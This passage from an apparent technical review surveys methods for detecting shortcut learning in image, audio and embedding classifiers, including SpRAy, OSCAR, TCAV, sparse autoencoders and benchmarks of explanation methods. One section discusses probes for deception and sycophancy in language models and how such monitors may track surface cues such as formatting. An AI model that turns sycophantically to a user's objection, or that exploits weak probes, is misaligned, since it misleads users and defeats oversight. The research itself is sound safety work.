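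The eigenvalues also help decide which classes to examine first. A class with several very small eigenvalues probably contains separate groups of heatmaps, which may mean that the model recognises the class in several ways.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best-known result of this approach concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches. The neural network was better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.12% against 59.99%. (Average precision measures how consistently a model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't.) But on horses the two were almost equal, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

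The heatmaps showed why the older model did so well on horses. About a fifth of the horse images carried a copyright tag from the same online picture library, usually at the bottom left, and the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. Editing the tag out of a horse image stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the classifier label it a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network. Researchers had used the image collection for years without noticing the problem.

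SpRAy divided the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four clusters. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright images and the other in wide images.

The neural network also had a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded non-square ones by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this often produced a uniform strip of blue sky, and SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted these strips. Other ways of making the images square lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and padding with random noise lowered it most. The researchers had missed this cue when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, so finding it is better evidence for SpRAy than finding the horse tag, which they already knew about.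 However, the network usually recognised the aeroplane itself and did not depend mainly on the strips.

Heatmaps can also correct a mistaken suspicion. The neural network performed better on horse images with hurdles, which suggested that it used the hurdles as a cue. But its heatmaps highlighted the horses, photographed from the front in mid-jump, and the riders' knees. The difference in accuracy alone could not have shown whether the network was using the hurdles or these other features.

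### SpRAy with rare and complex cues

The copyright tag was easy to find because it was small, distinctive, either present or absent, and common enough to form large clusters. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They trained image networks on five datasets and tried to use SpRAy to label which images contained the spurious cue. For four of the datasets, they used only 1,000 images and made two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of images, leaving 10 counterexamples in each class. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in 10 of the 500 images in one class and in half of the images in the other. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural imbalance.

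The table gives the accuracy of SpRAy's labels in the worst of the four groups in each setting. Accuracy here means the share of the images SpRAy assigned to a group that really belonged there.

| Dataset and version | Spurious cue | Lowest label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 81.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 98.4% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0% |
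| Smiling faces, asymmetric | Opacity of a watermark | No usable labels |
| Blond hair, symmetric | Gender | No usable labels |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | Gender | No usable labels |
| Tumour tissue, symmetric | Colour cast from the hospital | 72.7%, one class only |
| Tumour tissue, asymmetric | Colour cast from the hospital | 64.5% |
| Ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 63.4% |

The 20% figure comes from a group of 10 unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 images to this group, but only 6 belonged there. An auditor looking through those 30 images might still notice the watermark, so SpRAy can help suggest a cue even when its labels are too poor to measure the cue's effect.

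The failures do not all have the same explanation. In the asymmetric watermark setting, the network's worst-group accuracy was 1.0%, so it almost certainly relied heavily on the watermark, yet SpRAy still failed to separate the images. The hair-colour networks had worst-group accuracies of 38.2% and 40.6%. They seem to have relied less heavily on gender than the watermark network did on the watermark, which would leave a weaker pattern for SpRAy to detect.

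Even the successful results took a lot of manual work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, probably because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. The results depended most on which layer the scores came from. A middle layer worked better for background brightness, while layers near the output usually worked better for the more complex cues. Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters.

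Sometimes SpRAy found a different cue from the planted one. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar across the picture, which happened to appear in only one class, and it grouped some faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these groupings as failures because they wanted labels for the planted cue, but the groupings would be useful leads for an auditor with no particular cue in mind.

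### Segment attribution tables for cues that move

SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, so it may split one cue into several clusters. The copyright tag formed two clusters for this reason. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, propose grouping the scores by the name of the object instead. A separate segmentation model outlines parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". For each part, the auditor calculates:

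mean attribution = sum of heatmap scores inside the part ÷ number of pixels in the part

The auditor takes the absolute value of this mean, ranks the parts within each image, and averages the results over many images to produce a segment attribution table.

To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra images. They then put watermarks on all the zebra test images. The watermark stood out in the tables once it appeared on about 15% of the zebra training images. Its effect on accuracy became clear only at higher percentages. At 25%, accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The difference eventually reached 50 points, when the network used only the watermark.

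The researchers conclude that the tables reveal a shortcut before it affects accuracy. This is plausible, because a watermark can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. But a high rank does not measure how much the model relies on the watermark. Comparing the output probabilities with and without the watermark would show whether the early signal was real.

The method also worked on photographs in which each action usually took place in one kind of setting, such as climbing on a rock wall. For three actions, Hinns and Martens compared a network trained on these photographs with one trained on a more varied set. The more varied training raised the person's importance for all three actions, but the person ranked highest in only one of the six tables.

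A segment attribution table includes only the parts that the segmentation model finds. In the zebra experiment, the researchers themselves put "watermark" on the list of parts, so the result does not show that the method would discover an unexpected watermark. The formula also favours small parts with intense scores. A background of 10,000 pixels with a mean score of 0.001 contributes five times as much in total as a 100-pixel tag with a mean of 0.02, but the background ranks lower. The tables can also include total attribution, and an auditor should check both measures.

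### OSCAR and the comparison of three models

Some cues have no outline to segment. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray using signs spread across much of the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for cases where the auditor suspects that the network relies on a recorded attribute but doesn't know where that attribute shows in the image.

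OSCAR compares the heatmaps of three models. The test model is the one under audit. The attribute model predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex. The baseline model does the same task as the test model, but its training data are balanced so that the attribute does not help to predict the label. If the test model uses sex as a shortcut, its heatmaps should resemble those of the attribute model even after accounting for what both share with the baseline's heatmaps.

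The auditor divides the images into regions, ranks the regions in each heatmap by their mean score, and takes each region's median rank across all the images. This gives one list of ranks per model. A linear regression then removes from the test and attribute models' lists whatever the baseline's list can predict. The OSCAR score is the correlation between the remainders:

partial correlation = corr(*e*_test, *e*_attribute)

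Achara and colleagues tested the method on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, using training data in which gender or sex was strongly correlated with the label. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. They fell as the researchers added counterexamples to the training data, as they should if they track the shortcut. For the photographs they became negative, while for the X-rays they mostly moved towards zero. Achara and colleagues suggest that a change of sign indicates a cue in a few specific places, such as the lower face, and that a decline towards zero indicates a diffuse cue. This hypothesis is reasonable but not yet established, because it rests on only a few datasets.

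The experiments also illustrate the difference between encoding a cue and using it. A probe recovered gender with an AUC of 0.982 from the biased hair-colour network and 0.972 from the balanced baseline, even though the baseline had much higher worst-group accuracy and a much lower OSCAR score. The probe therefore could not distinguish the two networks, but the heatmap comparison could.

To test whether the regions identified by OSCAR mattered, a further experiment reduced the influence of shortcut regions inside the trained network and increased that of regions associated with the task. In one hair-colour network, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Applying the same adjustments at random locations gave an average of 21.1%. The effect was much smaller for chest X-rays, where one network improved from 25.9% to 30.3% and another fell slightly, from 34.6% to 33.4%. These results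 are good evidence that OSCAR found the right regions in the photographs, but weak evidence that it did so in the X-rays.

OSCAR requires labels for the attribute, enough data to train two more models, and images aligned well enough for a region to show the same thing in each. Its significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions of a smooth heatmap have similar scores, so the *p*-values are probably too small.

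### Several shortcut patterns in one dataset

Averaging over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adapting OSCAR to compare the three models separately for each image. Each image gets one map of regions that match the attribute model and another of regions that match the baseline. These pairs of maps are then sorted into recurring patterns, usually eight. One of the two sorting methods allows an image to be a mixture of several patterns.

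The researchers applied this method to five datasets and two kinds of network, and found that the patterns differed in the kinds of people they were associated with and in their error rates. In one hair-colour pattern, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Nine of the ten showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, a combination that was rare in the training data. This example is extreme because the researchers chose to display the two patterns with the highest error rates. In a fairer test, they estimated each pattern's error rate from half of the images, then ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors across datasets and networks, so the patterns can help an auditor decide which images to examine first.

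The evidence that the maps isolate the shortcut is less consistent. Hiding the regions that matched the baseline usually reduced accuracy more than hiding random regions, as expected if the model needs them for the task. Hiding the shortcut regions should have narrowed the accuracy gap between groups. It did for chest X-rays, but it widened the gap for birds and tumour tissue. One likely reason is that the mask covered only an eighth of the image, so most of a spurious background stayed visible.

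### Descriptions in words

All these image methods leave someone to work out what a highlighted region contains. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automate this step for sound recordings, and their method needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. Divide each clip into segments of 100 milliseconds, silence different combinations of segments, and record how the classifier's output changes.
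2. Train a simple model to predict the output from the pattern of silenced segments. Its importance scores show which moments mattered.
3. Keep the most important 10% of the clip and silence the rest.
4. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
5. Give a language model the descriptions of 30 clips per class and ask for five recurring concepts that distinguish the class. Keep a concept only if it emerges from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

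The researchers trained classifiers on five pairs of sounds that often occur together, such as applause and laughter. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse on clips without the accompanying sound, which was true of four of the five classifiers. The largest drop was for liquid sounds accompanied by female speech, where recall (averaged over the target class and the other classes) fell from 0.847 to 0.579.

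The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, with the labels "Laughter", "Male Speech" and "Speaking". For the fourth, birds accompanied by wind, it produced only "Continuous Sound", which an auditor would have to investigate by listening. The fifth classifier was trained on dogs with a clock in the background but had not learned a shortcut, and the method's output correctly included no clock label. This is a useful control because a method that merely described the recordings might have produced one, since the clock was present in every dog clip. However, it is only one case, and a ticking clock may be harder to pick out than speech.

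The method also did not name any of the accompanying sounds for the five classifiers trained without them. But it produced some odd concepts, including "Explosion" for applause and "Sneezing" for a small dog, because the audio models misidentified the clips. An auditor who didn't know which shortcuts to expect would have to check these concepts too.

UNBOX also describes a classifier's cues in words, using only its output probabilities. An auditor could therefore apply such a method to a commercial model with secret weights, provided the service returns probabilities and not just a final answer.

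### Choosing a method

If the auditor suspects a recorded attribute, such as sex or hospital, OSCAR can test it directly. The version that works image by image is preferable when the cue may look different in different patients. Both versions need access to the training data as well as the model. Without a recorded attribute, SpRAy allows a more open-ended search. Auditors should run it on several layers and inspect the clusters by eye. They should not treat a single undivided cluster as evidence that the model uses no shortcuts, particularly when counterexamples are rare.

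The choice of method also depends on the form of the cue. Segment attribution tables suit a visible object that appears in different places, such as a ruler or a watermark, but they cannot isolate a colour cast or a texture that covers the whole image. For these cues, OSCAR is more suitable if the attribute is known. If it is not, applying SpRAy to a deeper layer may separate cues that overlap in the pixels, although Delzer and Bender's results with colour casts were mixed.

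LRP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients all require access to the network's internals. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can still make heatmaps by hiding parts of the input, then summarise them in a segment attribution table or describe them in words. This takes many more queries, and masked inputs are unlike those the model was trained on. Combining methods is often practical. SpRAy or verbal descriptions can suggest a cue, which the auditor then labels in a sample of inputs and changes to see whether the model's output changes.

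## Looking for shortcut features inside the network

Two cues that share the same pixels look alike in a heatmap, but the network may still represent them separately. Auditors therefore also examine its activations, the numbers its units compute for each input. Many methods focus on the penultimate layer, because the network only has to multiply that layer's activations by weights and add up the results to get a score for each class.

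### Linear probes

A linear probe tries to recover a cue from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. If *a* is the list of activations, the probe estimates:

probability that the cue is present = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

The product *w* · *a* is the weighted sum, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The auditor records activations for inputs with and without the cue, fits *w* and *b* without changing the network, and measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs. High accuracy shows that the layer encodes the cue in a form that can be detected with a weighted sum of its activations.

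The later layers determine whether the cue affects the prediction. Suppose one unit tracks a disease and another tracks a hospital tag, and the score for "sick" is 3 × disease + 0 × tag. A probe can recover the tag perfectly, yet changing the tag unit never changes the score. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, argue more generally that a network with ReLU units can respond differently to two kinds of input only if a weighted sum can separate them at some layer, but that this separation need not affect the output. They also trained networks to classify clothing images in ten colours, and varied how closely colour matched clothing type. Probes could recover the colour from the activations even when it was random and therefore useless for the task.

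They propose probing gradients instead of activations. For each input, they add up the gradients of a component's outputs with respect to its own input. The resulting vector, which they call a centroid, describes how the component responds to small changes in its input. Probes trained on centroids recovered the colour only to the extent that it correlated with the clothing label. This result is promising, but it comes from a small, artificial task.

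A failed probe doesn't prove that a cue is absent, either. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a network on Waterbirds while applying a standard erasure method, which removes the difference between the average activations for land and water backgrounds. At the layer where they applied it, a newly fitted linear probe had an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still exceeded 0.98. Linear probes worked again within the next two layers.

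### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) goes a step further than a probe by measuring how the class score responds to a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random images. In some cases, 30 examples were enough.
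2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector, *v*, is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the concept.
3. For each image *x* of the class, compute how fast the class score rises as the activations move in that direction:

   *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

   Here *f*(*x*) is the layer's activations and *h* is the class score as a function of them.
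4. Compute the share of images for which the score rises:

   TCAV score = (images in the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) ÷ (all images in the class)

A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that moving the network's activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra images. Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

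On two widely used image networks, TCAV showed that red mattered for fire engines and, more worryingly, that "female" mattered for aprons. To test TCAV against a known answer, the researchers wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words, then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high without captions, and the picture's TCAV score was higher than the caption's. For cucumbers, both the picture's TCAV score and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable.

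TCAV also helped explain errors in a model that graded diabetic eye disease. The model gave weight to a type of aneurysm when predicting the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. This matched the model's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

A concept can have a high TCAV score but little effect, because the score counts only the direction of each change. A concept that raises the class score by a tiny amount in every image gets 1. The problem is worse in the penultimate layer, where the gradient consists of the class's weights. These are the same for every image, so the score for any single vector can only be 0 or 1. Auditors who use this layer should look at the size of *S* instead.

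The vector can also be unsuitable because the direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Fel and colleagues trained classifiers on Waterbirds with a penalty for relying on the background. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when they defined the background direction as the difference between average activations for water and land backgrounds, and about 80% when they used a probe's direction.

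### People judge the units of ImageNet classifiers

Probes and TCAV require the auditor to name a concept in advance. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, reversed the order: they picked the units that mattered most for each class and asked people what the units responded to. They used a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, because the units of such networks tend to correspond to things people can recognise. They ranked the 2,048 units of its penultimate layer by their average contribution to the class score:

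importance of unit *j* for class *i* = mean activation of *j* on images predicted as *i* × weight from *j* to *i*

Paid online workers then judged the top five units for each class. They saw 15 pictures per unit, according to the follow-up paper *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022): the five images that activated it most, a heatmap for each, and a version of each that the researchers had altered to activate the unit more strongly. Five workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The unit counted as core for that class if most of them chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose one of the other two answers.

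Across 232 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the workers judged 160 of 1,160 pairs of class and unit to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious pair. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and reported 4,370 core pairs and 630 spurious ones. Of these classes, 357 had at least one spurious unit, including 15 for which all five units were spurious.

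Whether a unit is judged core or spurious depends on the class it is paired with. One unit, which seems to respond to mountains, was judged core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot". "Core" is also a stricter label than "genuine", because it covers only parts of the object. A flame therefore counts as spurious for "matchstick", although it is good evidence that a match is present.

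Singla and colleagues then checked the labels by showing workers other images that strongly activated each unit and asking whether the heatmaps still highlighted the same thing. Most workers said yes for 96.5% of core pairs and 86.8% of spurious pairs, so the spurious labels are somewhat less dependable.

The counts probably understate the number of spurious cues. The workers saw only five units per class, and Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss cues without a location, such as gender. The labels describe only what one specially trained network responds to, so the researchers tested other networks by adding noise to the regions that these units highlighted. For "drake", a male duck, noise in the spurious regions cut a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, compared with less than 5% for the core regions.

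### A spurious score for each unit

If the dataset already records where a cue appears in each image, no one has to judge the units by eye. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, computed a Grad-CAM heatmap for each unit in the penultimate layer, kept only its strongest region, and measured how much of that region lay on the spurious cue. Averaged over *N* images, the neuron spurious score is:

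*s* = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (highlighted pixels on the cue ÷ all highlighted pixels)

A unit that highlights 200 pixels, 150 of them on the cue, scores 0.75 for that image.

Le and colleagues used skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appeared in 47% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. In a convolutional network, ResNet-18, the units' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Units scoring above 0.7 consistently highlighted the patch, and those below 0.2 usually highlighted the lesion. Units in between highlighted the patch in some images and the lesion in others. In a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the average score was only 0.23, and they could not find a clear set of units specific to the patch. Some of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the image, linked lesion and patch regions.

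Le and colleagues attribute the transformer's low scores to heatmaps that spread across the image. This explanation makes sense for a small patch, but not for Waterbirds, where the transformer's average was even lower, at 0.14. A heatmap that spread evenly over those images would fall mostly on the background and score high. An empty heatmap also scores zero, which may account for some of the difference. The result is reasonable evidence that patch units are harder to find in transformers, but weaker evidence that they don't exist.

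Even in the convolutional network, removing the most spurious units helped little. The network was least accurate on malignant lesions with a patch, a group the researchers had to create by inserting patches into test images. Disconnecting every unit with a score above 0.7 raised accuracy on these images from 37% to 40%. In another experiment, the researchers removed connections throughout the network that seemed to encode the patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions *without* a patch then fell from 57% to 49%, so some of those connections had also helped the network recognise cancer.

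### Recovering genuine features by retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still encode genuine features that have little effect on its predictions. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed a simple way to recover them, deep feature reweighting. Developers train the network as usual, then freeze every layer except the last and refit that layer by logistic regression on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

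In the example of the disease and tag units, suppose each unit equals +1 when its cue is present and −1 when it is absent, and the trained network's score for "sick" is disease + 4 × tag. A sick patient without a tag scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the network wrongly predicts "healthy". In the balanced data the tag no longer predicts the label, so the new last layer gives it little or no weight. The score then depends mainly on the disease unit, which the original network had already learned.

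Le and colleagues applied the method to both kinds of network. They also calculated the average spurious score of the units that the last layer still used.

| Network and data | Worst-group accuracy, before | After | Spurious score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, skin lesions | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
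| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The large gains show that the networks already encoded enough information to do much better on the worst group. The spurious scores hardly changed, even though the new last layer did not use between 37% and 89% of the old connections. Le and colleagues conclude that the method changes how the network combines its units, rather than simply discarding those that respond to the shortcut. The method can also lower average accuracy, which fell from 85% to 79% for the ResNet on skin lesions.

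Retraining is a useful diagnostic, but a success does not show whether the original network used the recovered features. It also does not show that the network learned them from the biased data, since these networks had already trained on ImageNet. If retraining fails, the genuine feature may be missing, or an earlier layer may have encoded it and a later one discarded it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, addressed the second possibility by retraining on features from all layers, and reported significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

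Fel and colleagues provide perhaps the clearest demonstration that a network can encode a shortcut without relying on it. They trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appeared on its usual background, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy in the worst group. Penalizing the output's dependence on the background direction raised this to at least 93%. With three of the penalties, the original probe could still detect the background almost perfectly, so a probe alone would not have shown that the network had stopped relying on the shortcut.

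### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are often hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these into features that each respond to one thing. It is a small second network that converts a list of activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original activations:

features: *h* = ReLU(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

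reconstruction: *â* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features:

loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ × Σ|*h*ⱼ|

The penalty, whose strength is λ, raises the loss when many features are active at once, so the autoencoder tends to represent each input with a few that fit it well. A top-*k* autoencoder instead keeps only the *k* strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Each feature's column in *W*₂ is the direction it adds to the reconstructed activations. An auditor can look at the images that activate a feature most, or set the feature to zero and see how the classifier's output changes.

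In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used this approach to suppress known shortcuts. They calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the presence of the cue, set the top 1% to zero, and passed the reconstructed activations to the unchanged last layer. With 25 labelled images per group, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifying skin lesions from 33.5% to 74.9%. Deep feature reweighting with the same images instead lowered it to 20.6%, and needed 200 images per group to reach 73.0%.

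The advantage did not hold on Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older network, where suppressing features reached at most 50.7%, while reweighting reached 56% to 58%. Surprisingly, for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed roughly level until the researchers had removed more than 70% of the features. Accuracy evidently did not depend on most of them, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that every suppressed feature encoded the shortcut.

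### Finding spurious concepts from the model's mistakes

These methods need labels for the spurious cue, or people to judge each unit. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) ranks concepts using only class labels and the model's mistakes. When a model mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the bird is usually visible, so the missing evidence for "waterbird" is more likely to be the water background. When it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the background probably supplied misleading evidence. Correcting the first kind of error should therefore add the spurious concept, and correcting the second should remove it.

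The method works on one class at a time:

1. Cut patches from the images that the model assigned to the class, and record their activations.
2. Split the activations into a few concepts (ten per class for Waterbirds) by non-negative matrix factorisation. This expresses each patch as a sum of concepts in amounts that can be zero or positive, but never negative.
3. For each misclassified image, move the activations one step in the direction that reduces the loss. The model's weights stay fixed.
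4. Check which concepts the step switched on or off.

The bias score of a concept is:

bias score = ½ × (net share of missed cases where the step switches it on + net share of false alarms where the step switches it off)

Suppose the model missed 100 waterbirds, and the step increased the number with an active "water" concept from 10 to 80. Among 50 landbirds that the model called waterbirds, the step reduced that number from 45 to 10. The changes are 70 out of 100 and 35 out of 50, which both equal 0.7, so the bias score is 0.7.

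On Waterbirds, concepts with scores above 0.55 mostly highlighted the background. Suppressing them in the trained model raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%, so the method had probably found concepts the model relied on. On CelebA, where gender is the spurious cue for hair colour, suppression raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. The evidence here is weaker because the results of random suppression varied widely, with an average of 45.4%. The CelebA concepts correlated only slightly with gender and seemed to represent hair shape and length, which may carry some of the same information as gender.

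Vitry and colleagues chose the 0.55 threshold using datasets where they knew the spurious cue. In their test on coloured digits, models trained without the shortcut never produced a score above 0.7, so scores between 0.55 and 0.7 could still be false alarms. The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse. Its central assumption can fail when the object is hard to see, because the step might then add a missing genuine feature.

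### A language model judges features of chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues, at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, used a language model to judge features for classifiers of pneumothorax (collapsed lung). They selected 1,152 chest X-rays so that every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. They took activations from a pretrained network called RAD-DINO and used a sparse autoencoder to split them into 12,288 features, with at most 64 active in each part of an image. They kept the 120 features that best separated patients with and without pneumothorax, then asked the language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe each one and score it from 0 to 10.

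In the first prompt, they asked whether a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 features scored at least 8. In the second, they asked only whether it marked something other than evidence of pneumothorax, and 38 features scored at least 8, including electrodes, printed text and image borders as well as drains. The second prompt is closer to a real audit because it doesn't name the cue.

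The researchers used the selected features to estimate which X-rays contained the cue and derived directions from the differences in activations. They then trained a last layer with a penalty for relying on those directions. Ordinary training reached 33.3% in the worst group, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. With the features the language model chose, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result. The directions also overlapped almost completely with the one the researchers calculated from drain labels.

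This is good evidence that the language model identified useful features, but the process was not fully automatic, because it needed drain labels. The researchers used them to choose the 600 images from which they derived the directions, half with drains and half without, and to tune the penalty by worst-group accuracy. The test set was also small, with 25 patients per group. The accuracy gains don't show that each individual score was right, which would require comparing the scores with a radiologist's judgements.

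### Auditing embeddings without the classifier

Hospitals may have only a model's embeddings, the lists of activations that summarise each input. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, present a toolkit with more than 20 methods for checking whether embeddings reveal an attribute such as sex or race beyond what the diagnosis explains. In symbols, the question is whether:

I(*E*; *A* | *Y*) > 0

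Here *E* is the embedding, *A* the attribute and *Y* the diagnosis. G-AUDIT's corrected detectability score is the same kind of conditional measure, but computed from the inputs instead of the embedding.

The toolkit counts how many methods raise an alarm, but this count can mislead. In tests on artificial embeddings, three of the 12 methods always raised an alarm even without a planted signal, and four others never did, however strong the signal. The remaining five could distinguish embeddings with a planted signal from those without one, at least for the smallest embeddings.

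On CheXpert chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 methods detected sex, depending on the network that produced the embeddings. Three of the 13 always report a shortcut, and without them the count was three to five of ten. The count for race fell from six or seven to three or four. On MIMIC-CXR, only two of the ten detected race.

Linear probes easily detected sex but missed race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks encode race in a weaker or nonlinear form. This is possible, but the evidence that they encode race at all may depend heavily on one clustering method. Of the five methods that most often raised an alarm on the X-rays, three always raise one. A fourth always raised one on artificial embeddings with 512 dimensions and no planted signal, and RAD-DINO's embeddings have even more dimensions (768). Cajas and colleagues also caution that detecting an attribute doesn't establish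 that a model relies on it.

### What text probes respond to

Researchers also use probes to detect unwanted behaviour in language models, and these probes can learn shortcuts too. For example, a probe trained on deceptive and honest replies might learn differences in length, formatting or stock phrases.

Fel and colleagues examined this problem for sycophancy, here a model's tendency to abandon its answer when a user objects. They used the difference between average activations with and without sycophancy as a probe, which separated the two kinds of reply with an AUC of 0.981. But the words and symbols that activated the probe most formed a pattern much like that of a random direction. A language model that was not told the probe's purpose labelled these words and symbols mostly as formatting, boilerplate and the boundaries of sentences or sequences. Its labels referred to stance or agreement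 only in the first eight layers, where the probe responded to the opening words of the replies used to build it.

These results give reason to suspect that the probe reads only surface cues, but they don't prove it. The same direction could steer the model towards sycophantic replies, so it had some connection to the behaviour. A language model may also store information about a whole sentence at the full stop, so a probe that responds to punctuation could be reading that information.

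Probes for truth have a similar ambiguity, since true statements are often also more probable text. Walker and colleagues built probes that distinguished likely from unlikely words, then applied them to true and false statements. Probes based on centroids transferred better than those based on activations, which the researchers take as a sign that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement. The probes could also transfer because plausibility helps to tell true from false statements in these datasets. An auditor could separate these explanations by testing the probes on implausible truths and plausible falsehoods matched in length and format.

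## How often explanation methods miss shortcuts or report false ones

To measure how often an explanation method is wrong, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. They create these models by planting a cue in one class of the training data, and they train normal models on data without the cue. After checking that only the models trained with the cue rely on it, they compare explanations from the two groups. A method can fail by missing the planted shortcut or by reporting it in a normal model.

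### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) applied this design to heatmaps, to TCAV (which measures how a class score responds to a named concept) and to rankings of the most influential training images. In their main task, a network sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. They gave the images of one age group a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They also ran the experiment on knee X-rays and dog photographs.

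To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to the target class, meaning the class with the planted cue:

spurious score = images that switch to the target class when the cue is added ÷ all images tested

Suppose a model assigns 400 untagged X-rays to other age groups. If adding the tag moves 360 of them to the target group, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The results therefore cover only very strong reliance on a cue, which should be the easiest kind to detect.

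They compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1 and random images score close to 0. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. There were three measures:

- Known-cue detection compares the spurious model's heatmaps of images containing the cue with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
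- Cause for concern compares the spurious and normal models' heatmaps of images without the cue. A high score is bad, because an auditor who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm compares the two models' heatmaps of images containing the cue. A high score is bad, because the normal model then appears to use the cue too. A variant compares the normal model's heatmaps with the ideal one.

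The table shows the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

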